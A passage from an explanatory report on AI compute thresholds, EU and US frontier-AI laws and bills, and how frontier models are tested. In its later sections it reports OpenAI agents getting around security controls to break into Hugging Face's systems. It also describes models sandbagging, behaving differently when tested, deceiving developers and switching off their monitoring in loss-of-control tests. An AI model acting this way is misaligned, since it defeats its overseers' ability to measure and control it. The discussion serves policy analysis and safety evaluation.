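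Operations are harder to count when a model uses more unusual arithmetic. Some experimental networks use one-bit weights and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula might fall to 0.16 for such a network. They get this figure by dividing 6 by the energy saving, which is a doubtful way to count operations, since an addition that uses little energy is still an operation. The 2023 American order covered integer operations as well as floating-point ones. The AI Act's threshold mentions only floating-point operations, and the Commission's instruction about precision doesn't make clear how to count integer ones.

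Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models whose developers had published enough information, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Earlier work had found differences of up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues proposed that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product.

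The Commission chose a lighter rule, which lets a developer use any method as long as it documents its assumptions and believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. The average gap between the methods is larger than that margin, so a developer near the threshold could honestly estimate a figure above or below it, depending on the method. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would be acceptable even if the true figure were 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold. These differences don't affect whether a model at several times the threshold is covered.

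### What belongs in the total

Heim and Koessler advise counting only pre-training compute, which would avoid most of the disputes that follow, but European law doesn't allow it. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes compute used for all activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission derives from this a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

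Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower test that counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. The table compares the two approaches.

| Computation | In the Commission's total? | In Erben and colleagues' total? |
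|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating unpublished synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | Only if the data depend on the model's current state |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | No, if other developers could reuse it |
| Training models that the developer later merges | Yes | Yes, with any shared base counted once |
| Training the teacher in distillation | No | No, if the teacher stays fixed |
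| Failed experiments and abandoned runs | No | No |
| Safety evaluations and red-teaming | No | No |

**Fine-tuning** usually adds little to the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on chosen examples took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1 per cent of its pre-training compute. The research institute AllenAI later used Llama to build a model called Tülu and trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. That stage raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2 but took only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is too little to make a difference under any counting rule.

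**Reinforcement learning** can add much more compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of its R1 model's compute for post-training. Reinforcement learning uses compute both to generate the model's attempts at a task and to learn from them.

The Commission's annex on counting doesn't mention these attempts by name. It excludes the training of reward models, which score the attempts. But the general rule suggests counting the attempts themselves, because they resemble unpublished synthetic data and contribute directly to what the model learns. The test from Erben and colleagues also suggests counting them. Erben and colleagues illustrate the test with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Producing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from it took about 10^11, so a count that ignored the generated games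 would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation.

In an example from the Commission, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the computation behind all 100. Suppose the model generates the samples itself, they are all the same length, and one unit is one operation per parameter for every token in a sample. Generating a sample takes two units and training on it takes six, so generating all 100 takes 200 units and training on ten takes 60. The developer has to keep records of the samples it discards, because applying the usual formula to the training data alone would give 60 units instead of 260.

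**Synthetic data** from any model fall under the same rule if the developer keeps them private. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell them apart from other public text. A developer could therefore reduce its official total by publishing a dataset it had generated, but this would also give the data to its competitors, which should discourage the practice. Erben and colleagues would exempt most reusable synthetic data, public or private, on the grounds that an auditor can't easily find out which model generated a dataset. They acknowledge that this fits poorly with recital 111.

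**Abandoned runs** don't count toward the total if the developer reuses only what people learned from them. If the developer continues training from an abandoned run's weights, that run's compute counts, because the Commission includes the training behind any existing weights that go into the new model.

That rule also covers **merged models**. If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into one mixture-of-experts model, the Commission's wording points to a total of 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest model, because combining models adds less ability than the summed compute suggests. They admit that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's approach is harder to exploit, but it probably overstates what the merged model can do.

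The Commission leaves evaluations and red-teaming out of the compute count, so a company doesn't come closer to the threshold by testing its model more. It makes no exception for training meant to make a model safer. Erben and colleagues advise against such an exception because safety training can also add capability, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles meant to limit gaming, avoid discouraging responsible risk reduction, and let companies and countries apply the rules consistently. These aims can conflict. For example, exempting safety training from the count would reward careful developers, but it would also give every developer a reason to relabel ordinary fine-tuning as safety work.

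### Distillation and other loopholes

Excluding the teacher's training is the most generous of the Commission's choices. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how a developer could take advantage of it. The developer trains a teacher above the threshold, never puts it on the market, and uses it to train a smaller student below the threshold, which it sells. Under the Commission's later guidelines, the developer would have to count the compute used to generate the teacher's unpublished text for the student, but that may be far less than the compute used to train the teacher.

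Pistillo and Villalobos would apply the legal duties to the student model whenever its teacher model exceeded the threshold, whether or not the developer had released the teacher. They also suggest that regulators account for up to a tenfold reduction in compute when a developer reuses a model this way.

The tenfold figure is rough. One example given for it, TinyBERT, has 7.5 times fewer parameters than its teacher. Another is a set of reinforcement-learning programs that needed 9.58 times fewer training steps with the help of teachers. Neither number directly measures the reduction in total compute. In the one comparison that plots performance against training compute, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. But MiniMA's developers reported using 50 times less. The case for looking at the teacher doesn't depend on the exact figure, and a rule based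 on the teacher's own total compute wouldn't need one.

Pistillo and Villalobos also discuss model expansion, in which a developer adds parameters to a trained model and trains it further. They estimate that this can save 20 to 76 per cent of the compute. Under the Commission's rule on existing weights, the earlier training should count toward the total. For heavier use of inference, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can usually substitute for about a hundredfold increase in training compute.

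### When another company changes the model

Fine-tuning becomes harder to handle when a different company does it. The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama at the end of 2024, and no regulator could review them all. To separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining in disguise, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that American regulators count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15 per cent of the original training compute.

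They reached that number by calculation, without running any fine-tuning experiments. In data from DeepMind's 2022 work on the Chinchilla model, a model's loss varied by about 1 per cent for reasons unrelated to its compute. To be 95 per cent sure of a real improvement, they therefore looked for a fall of 2 per cent. They took loss to fall in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, so the required increase is

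0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 per cent more compute, which they rounded up to 15.

The calculation finds the smallest statistically detectable change in average text prediction, not the point at which a model gains a dangerous skill. It also assumes that fine-tuning works like more pre-training, although developers usually fine-tune on narrow, carefully chosen data. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute. The result is also sensitive to the exponent. Changing it from −0.15 to −0.10 would raise the answer from 14.4 to 22 per cent. A threshold of 15 per cent is defensible as a way to spare regulators from handling tens of thousands of small modifications, but nobody knows enough to justify giving the figure to a decimal place.

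The Commission gives a company that modifies someone else's model the legal duties of a provider, the Act's term for the company responsible for a model, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model was above the systemic-risk threshold, the modified model also counts as posing systemic risk, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is itself above the EU's threshold for a new model. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently be large enough to qualify, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

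The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's training compute because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original total uses a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original counts as a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose starting at 10^23 FLOP.

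The rule leaves a gap just below the main threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the first company never crossed the threshold and the second added only 22 per cent of the original compute, so neither appears to have to notify anyone under the guidelines. If the first company had done all the training itself, it would have had to notify. The one-third criterion is only indicative, and the Commission can still designate a model on other grounds, but only if it learns that the model exists.

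### Estimating before the run

The Commission expects developers to estimate their total compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer reports the estimate to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it reached that figure. Erben and colleagues think a developer can be confident of the figure once it has allocated its chips and fixed the training plan, usually between a few days and two weeks before the run.

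A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting. The Commission treats everything the same developer does to a model after pre-training starts, including updates after release, as part of that model's life. A model that starts at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later receives 1.5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning therefore crosses the threshold, even though neither stage reaches it alone. This suits companies that update their models continually, though Erben and colleagues point out that with continuous training there may be no clear moment when the developer "knows".

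The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. It appears not to have amended the counting rules since July 2025. The threshold is also still 10^25 FLOP in the Commission's text of Article 51, consolidated to 27 July 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one in April 2026.

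### What an outsider can check

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can count the parameters and see how many are active for each token. The number of training tokens can't be worked out from the weights, so outsiders have to trust the developer for that part of the first formula. For a closed model, they have to trust the developer for the parameter count as well.

Outsiders can check more of the inputs to the hardware formula. The manufacturer publishes the chip's peak speed, and a cloud company's billing records show the number of chips and the hours. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies use such records for "compute accounting". A customer's total use is an upper limit on the compute in any single training run, even if the company doesn't know what the customer was doing.

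A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 100 days can perform at most 8.5 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, so they can't have crossed the European threshold on those chips alone. In 8-bit arithmetic the maximum is about 1.7 × 10^25, so the records can't rule out a crossing. The method also fails if the customer splits the work between several cloud companies, and it adds little if the developer owns the data centre.

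Only the developer knows the exact share of its chips' peak performance it achieved, the number format, how much of its computing went into one model rather than another, how many generated samples it discarded, and whether an unreleased teacher model was involved. The Commission can ask for this information, but the answers still come from the developer's own records. The Commission's AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

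Regulators can check those answers for inconsistencies by comparing the results of the two formulas, estimating chip-hours from the electricity used, or investigating a model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap between the two estimates as evidence of a breach. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a small understatement would be hard to prove. A developer could also avoid any gap by halving both the reported number of tokens and the reported share of peak performance, so that both estimates come to half the true total. Erben and colleagues say the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to catch this.

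## Where the laws draw the line and what they require above it

A developer that trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP normally has to test it for dangerous capabilities under EU law. California's law on frontier models doesn't cover that model, because its threshold is ten times the EU's. At 3 × 10^26 FLOP, both laws apply. The EU requires evaluations, while California mostly requires a large developer to publish how it manages risk and then follow what it published.

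The table lists enacted laws first, then bills pending in California and Washington in December 2026, and finally two past measures. A dash means that a point doesn't apply or is unconfirmed.

| Measure | Threshold and added condition | When duties begin | Duty to test | Power to block | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice due two weeks after the developer meets the threshold or knows it will | Yes | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
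| California SB 53 | 10^26; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Framework in place throughout; report by release | Only what the developer's framework promises | No | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As California | As California | As California | No | $1 million, then $3 million | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; applies from January 2027 |
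| Illinois SB 315 | As California | As California; framework and audit from January 2028 | As California, plus a yearly outside audit of compliance | No | $1 million, then $3 million (engrossed text) | Signed 6 July 2026 |
| California AB 1 | 10^25; strongest duties above $100 million yearly research spending | Before internal use and before release | Yes, a risk assessment | Emergency orders | — | Introduced 7 December 2026 |
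| California SB 27 | 10^25 and over $1 billion yearly research spending | From 1 April 2027 | No, but reports on capabilities | Limits on research use and on the rate of progress | $1 million or a share of revenue not yet set, per violation per day | Introduced 7 December 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | — | — | Yes, through independent organisations | Yes | — | Introduced July 2026; revised version pending on 4 December |
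| MONITOR Act | — | Before release | Yes, through independent organisations | Yes, release needs approval | — | Introduced by 4 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | — | Before internal or external deployment | Yes, by government evaluators | Yes | — | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and over $100 million training cost | Before training | Yes | Ban on unreasonably risky releases | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Vetoed September 2024 |
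| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological models | When a developer plans or starts a run | No, only a report of results | No | — | Revoked January 2025 |

The American figure of 10^26 comes from the executive order, and state legislators kept using it after the order was revoked. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 (*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*). Beyond disclosure, it would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause mass harm before using or releasing it, and barred them from releasing it if an unreasonable risk remained. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it selected models by size and cost, regardless of the settings in which people would use them. The state bills of 2025 dropped some of SB 1047's most disputed parts, such as liability for developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

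### A presumption in Europe

The EU AI Act applies stricter duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category based on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. When the developer notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model is an exception because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

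The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold. The American state laws, however, make 10^26 operations part of the definition of a frontier model, so officials can't exempt a harmless model above that line or include a dangerous one below it.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming, and to document the results. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under the Act's recitals, evaluation should take place especially before the model first goes on the market. But the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model, and makes the first judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

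After that judgement, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. It can't stop a training run in Texas, but a company that wants European customers has a strong reason to cooperate.

The possible fines are also much larger than in the American states. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, a fine of 3 per cent would be $1.5 billion. New York's highest penalty for a repeated violation is $3 million, although a state could pursue several violations at once.

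### Three states that chose disclosure

California, New York and Illinois now use the same basic template for their frontier AI safety laws, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law is the most recent of the three.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

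Smaller frontier developers have fairly light duties. When they release a model, they must publish basic facts about it, such as its languages, intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

From January 2028, a large developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. In the framework, the company has to explain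 how it decides whether a model is capable of contributing to such an incident, what it does about the risk, and how it handles the risk from using its models internally.

The Act lets the developer choose which tests to run and decide which results count as dangerous. But the developer must follow its own framework and, when it releases a model, summarise its risk assessments and their results. A company that has promised to run biological evaluations therefore breaks the law if it skips them. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, an earlier version of the bill, sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a large developer that fails to follow its framework, and up to $3 million for later violations. Because companies are bound by their own frameworks, they have a reason to write vague ones, which are harder to violate.

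Illinois tries to counter this with a yearly outside audit. It was the first state to require one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the audit covers compliance with the Act, so an auditor who never tested the model could approve a company that had carefully followed a weak framework.

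The state can't block a release over poor results in the developer's own tests. From January 2027, the engrossed text would prohibit a large developer from developing or deploying a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement. But the statement mostly covers the company's addresses, owners and contacts, and the text describes no safety review before filing. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that makes over $500 million.

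New York's legislators originally passed a stronger version of the law in 2025. It would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. It also covered distilled models and included a $100 million floor on compute cost. The March 2026 amendments replaced the floor and the distillation clause with California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

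Without the distillation clause, developers can again use the loophole Pistillo and Villalobos described, by selling a small student model distilled from a covered teacher model. If the template works as it does in Illinois, a large developer still has to assess the risks of using the teacher internally. But it doesn't have to publish a frontier report on the student, which is the model customers get.

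### Is disclosure enough?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. AI companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

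SB 53's first year in force exposed a problem with this approach. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got around security controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, it is unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year met SB 53's reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from voluntary reports.

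Under the Illinois definitions, loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. An intrusion that injures nobody could therefore go unreported even if it revealed a serious weakness in how the company controls its models.

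A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Common Cause concluded that disclosure wasn't enough. In a 16 September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), it called for binding standards set by government and for mandatory, independent evaluations before developers deploy models internally or externally.

These arguments are partly compatible. Disclosure is a sensible way to find out which tests work, but only if the definition of reportable incidents is broad enough to include the informative ones. Disclosure also can't prevent harm from a model whose developer has honestly described an inadequate safety plan.

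### California's plan to lower the line

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would bring California's disclosure law, SB 53, much closer to a testing rule. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on 7 December 2026. It would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 FLOP, according to *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text (Mowshowitz, 2026).

According to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers. The California Office of Emergency Services could also issue emergency orders, for example to contain an incident.

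The bill would also classify developers as large if they spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, replacing SB 53's threshold of $500 million in revenue. This would close a gap. A laboratory that has raised $2 billion from investors but has no product may have almost no revenue, so it could train one of the world's most capable models and still avoid most of SB 53's requirements.

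David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would eventually cover start-ups. Falling training costs support his objection. At Heim and Koessler's prices and the rate of improvement they cite, a main training run now costs about $3 million at 10^25 FLOP and $31 million at 10^26. A well-funded start-up could easily afford the $3 million run.

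The forecast number of models for the end of 2028 is less alarming, because a threshold ten times lower covers only about twice as many models. Many of those will come from companies already above the higher threshold, for which the lower one mainly adds smaller models.

Mowshowitz replies to such concerns that AB 1 and SB 27 meaningfully restrict only frontier laboratories. His reply is convincing for the most burdensome duties, since a start-up that spends $3 million on a training run is unlikely to spend $100 million a year on research, but it is less convincing for the risk assessments. The official summary requires embedded evaluators only for large developers, but it requires risk assessments of "developers" without specifying their size. If the final text applies this requirement to everyone above 10^25 FLOP, some start-ups will have to do assessments, at a cost that depends on what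 an assessment must include.

The Illinois definition adds the compute used for any later fine-tuning to that of the original training run, which could create a separate problem for start-ups that modify other companies' models. If AB 1 uses similar wording with the lower threshold, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B would count as a frontier model, because the original is already above 10^25 FLOP. It is less clear whether the start-up would count as its developer. Illinois defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which could refer to the start-up's own compute or to the total. California could settle this with a rule like the Commission's one-third criterion for modified models.

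The main argument for the lower threshold is that algorithms have improved. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP at the time of President Biden's order would need a little under 5 × 10^24 today. A threshold of 10^25 at the end of 2026 therefore exempts more capable models than 10^26 did when the order adopted it. Lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 28 months of progress.

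If a law requires only a risk assessment, 10^25 seems the better threshold, because an unnecessary assessment does less harm than failing to assess a model that needed it. For a requirement to host embedded evaluators, the spending condition matters more than either compute threshold.

The Center for Data Innovation argues that the legal definition should move with the frontier. In Illinois, a state agency can only recommend changes to the definition, and its first report is due by January 2029. If the trend Ho and colleagues describe continues, the compute needed for a given ability will fall about twelvefold between the signing of the Act and then.

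### SB 27 and the billion-dollar developers

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, also uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but its purpose is to slow AI research. Its main restrictions apply to a "very large frontier developer", which must have trained at least one model above that threshold and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development, including compute and staff pay, over the last 12 months. A start-up that crosses the compute threshold on a small budget would be exempt from these restrictions.

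*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's two main mechanisms. One would limit the percentage of its compute that a developer could use for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The other would make the developer wait for a period after it last changed a model's weights before using the model to automate its own frontier research. During that period, the developer could still train and evaluate the model, sell access to it, or use it for safety and security work. Customers might therefore get a new model before the developer's own research teams could make full use of it.

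Both mechanisms would start on 1 April 2027, but the bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or require that a minimum share of compute go to safety. White (2026) reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session starts in earnest only on 4 January. A California law normally needs an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote in both houses to take effect as quickly as SB 27 would.

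Lifland and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that advised one of the bill's co-sponsors. They strongly support the bill but consider the 10^25 threshold one of its biggest weaknesses, because models below it are exempt from both mechanisms. They expect that, during a wait of several months, a new model below the threshold could outperform the older, larger models still available. Companies could then continue their automated research with small models.

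At past rates of progress, this would probably take longer. To match an older model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a developer staying below 10^25 needs more than a tenfold gain in efficiency. That would take about 28 months at Ho and colleagues' rate and a year at the median rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The exemption would undermine a wait of a few months only if progress has become much faster, or if distillation and reinforcement learning help small models far more than they have on average in the past. Both are plausible now that AI systems do more of the research. Removing the exemption would also do little harm, because the billion-dollar condition already protects small companies.

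The same threshold affects who counts as a very large developer, because Lifland and colleagues read the $1 billion condition as including only research on models above 10^25 FLOP. A company might avoid the cap by moving enough work to smaller models. It might also rely on research by start-ups, which could use the company's newest models without a waiting period.

Enforcement would also start late. Companies would report how they divided their compute, but independent verification would begin only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit them. Each developer could also choose its own method of counting operations, so a company with several kinds of chip could pick the method and the assignment of work that made its research share look smallest. The counting disputes described in the previous section would matter much more here, because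 developers would have to measure a share of their compute continually rather than show once that a model had crossed a threshold.

### Three bills in Congress and a company's draft

Three federal bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills but gives no compute threshold for any of them.

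The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists three notable differences between that draft's definitions and those in the state laws, and none concerns compute. This suggests that the draft used the same threshold as the state laws, 10^26 FLOP, though the revised FRONTIER Act may use a different one.

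One of the three differences is that a company would need more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer at all. Under the state laws, revenue only separates large frontier developers from the rest. A condition like this would answer most of the objection about start-ups, but it would also exempt a well-funded laboratory that has no products.

The bills differ more clearly in who tests a model and what happens after the test. **The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. It relies on private groups, called independent verification organisations, to examine developers. In the earlier draft, a federal centre would license these organisations, and each violation would cost a developer $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice, a technology industry group,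 objected that the audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk.

The July version of the bill would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. It would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The revised version doesn't override stronger state laws, and Obernolte hasn't formally backed it.

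**The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would also use independent organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. This is a licensing system for releases, similar to the "release gate" that Belfield proposed. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Because approval applies to release, the bill's reach depends heavily on how it treats models that a company only uses internally.

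**The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, or how much they put into developing new models. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

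Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills. Its main weakness is that most measures would take 18 months to start, although the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately. The draft has one Republican backer.

Anthropic had also sent lawmakers its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim also worries that passing a weak law would make it harder to pass a stronger one later.

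A federal law's effect on stricter state rules could matter as much as its threshold. The draft Great American AI Act would block state and local laws on AI model development for three years, which could conflict with California's new proposals, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). None of the three federal bills had become law by 4 December 2026. Any that Congress doesn't pass before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

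## The tests, and who decides on the result

A developer can test a model at any point from the first plan for a training run to the latest update after release. Early tests leave more time to act on a bad result, but they examine something less like the system people will use.

### When to test

Before training, there is no model to examine. The developer can forecast the loss and test smaller models built with the same methods, but either may miss a dangerous skill that appears only at full size. A review at this stage is more useful for checking the developer's preparations, such as how it will protect the weights, where it will run risky tests and which results would make it stop.

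During training, software regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, which testers can study while the run continues. If a rule required a test each time the compute doubled, a run going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would need tests at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25 and another at the end. In a 100-day run at a steady pace, the model would receive another 14 per cent of its total compute during a two-week test. A checkpoint also hasn't been through post-training, so it may fail tasks that the finished model could do easily. Testers can partly correct for this by fine-tuning the checkpoint and giving it tools, but this takes more time.

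A test before internal deployment is the last one before the model starts working on the developer's own code and computers. It can show what a nearly finished model can do and whether the model tries to get around controls. The developer may not have built the product's safeguards yet, so the test can't show how well they will hold against customers.

A test before release can include those safeguards, but it comes too late to prevent theft or harm inside the company. Outsiders may also find weaknesses that the testers missed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards meant to limit its use for some hacking tasks. The US government soon became concerned about a possible way around them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*.

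A released model may need a new test after further training, or when it gets better tools or a larger inference budget. The training compute used for these changes is a poor guide to when a new test is needed. De Mooy (2026) adds in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that important abilities increasingly come from groups of agents that share memory and use each other's output, while under current rules each model is examined on its own.

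If a regulator could require only one of these tests, the one before internal deployment would probably be the best choice. It covers models that a company never sells, and a company that does sell its model has commercial reasons to check the safeguards anyway.

### From a score to a decision

Most of the tests concern cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. For cyberattacks, testers give the model a flawed program and see whether it can exploit the flaw. Success is easy to score because the model has to retrieve a hidden string as proof. Testers can't ask a model to help make a real biological weapon, so they use exam questions, laboratory troubleshooting problems and trials that compare novices working with and without the model. Each covers only part of the work of making a weapon. For loss of control, testers give the model a chance to do something forbidden, such as switching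 off its monitoring, and see whether it does.

To set a danger level, a developer can start from a harmful event and work backwards. It might imagine a small criminal group attacking a hospital network, list the skills the group lacks, and choose test tasks that require those skills. It then decides what score would mean that the model could supply them. The alarm has to be set below that score. If the danger level is 50 per cent and new versions of the model typically gain 20 points between tests, an alarm set above 30 per cent could go off too late. People have to choose all these numbers, and two careful teams could easily choose different ones.

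A safety case connects the test results to the decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The simplest argument is that the model isn't capable of causing the harm. Once tests rule out that argument, the developer has to argue that its safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model wouldn't attempt it. Both are harder to show, because safeguards can fail in ways nobody has tried and good behaviour in a test may not continue elsewhere. A useful safety case also lists the observations that would prove it wrong and who must act on them.

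### How much a clean result proves

A model can pass a test and still be dangerous, because an attacker can make more attempts than the testers did. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 1 per cent of independent attempts, it has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of failing all 100 attempts in a test, but an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Better instructions, tools or fine-tuning could raise the success rate further. Testers therefore have to put in about as much effort as a serious attacker would. Their report also needs to describe that effort, because readers can't judge the score without it.

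Testing is also becoming harder as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report that the abilities that could speed up AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. METR is the evaluation organisation that grew out of ARC Evals.

Testers can't necessarily overcome sandbagging by trying harder, because a model that deliberately underperforms can keep doing so even with better tools. A model that recognises a test may also act more cautiously than it would in real use. The clearest recent evidence that models reason about how people will score them comes from a test that went badly wrong.

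### The Hugging Face incident

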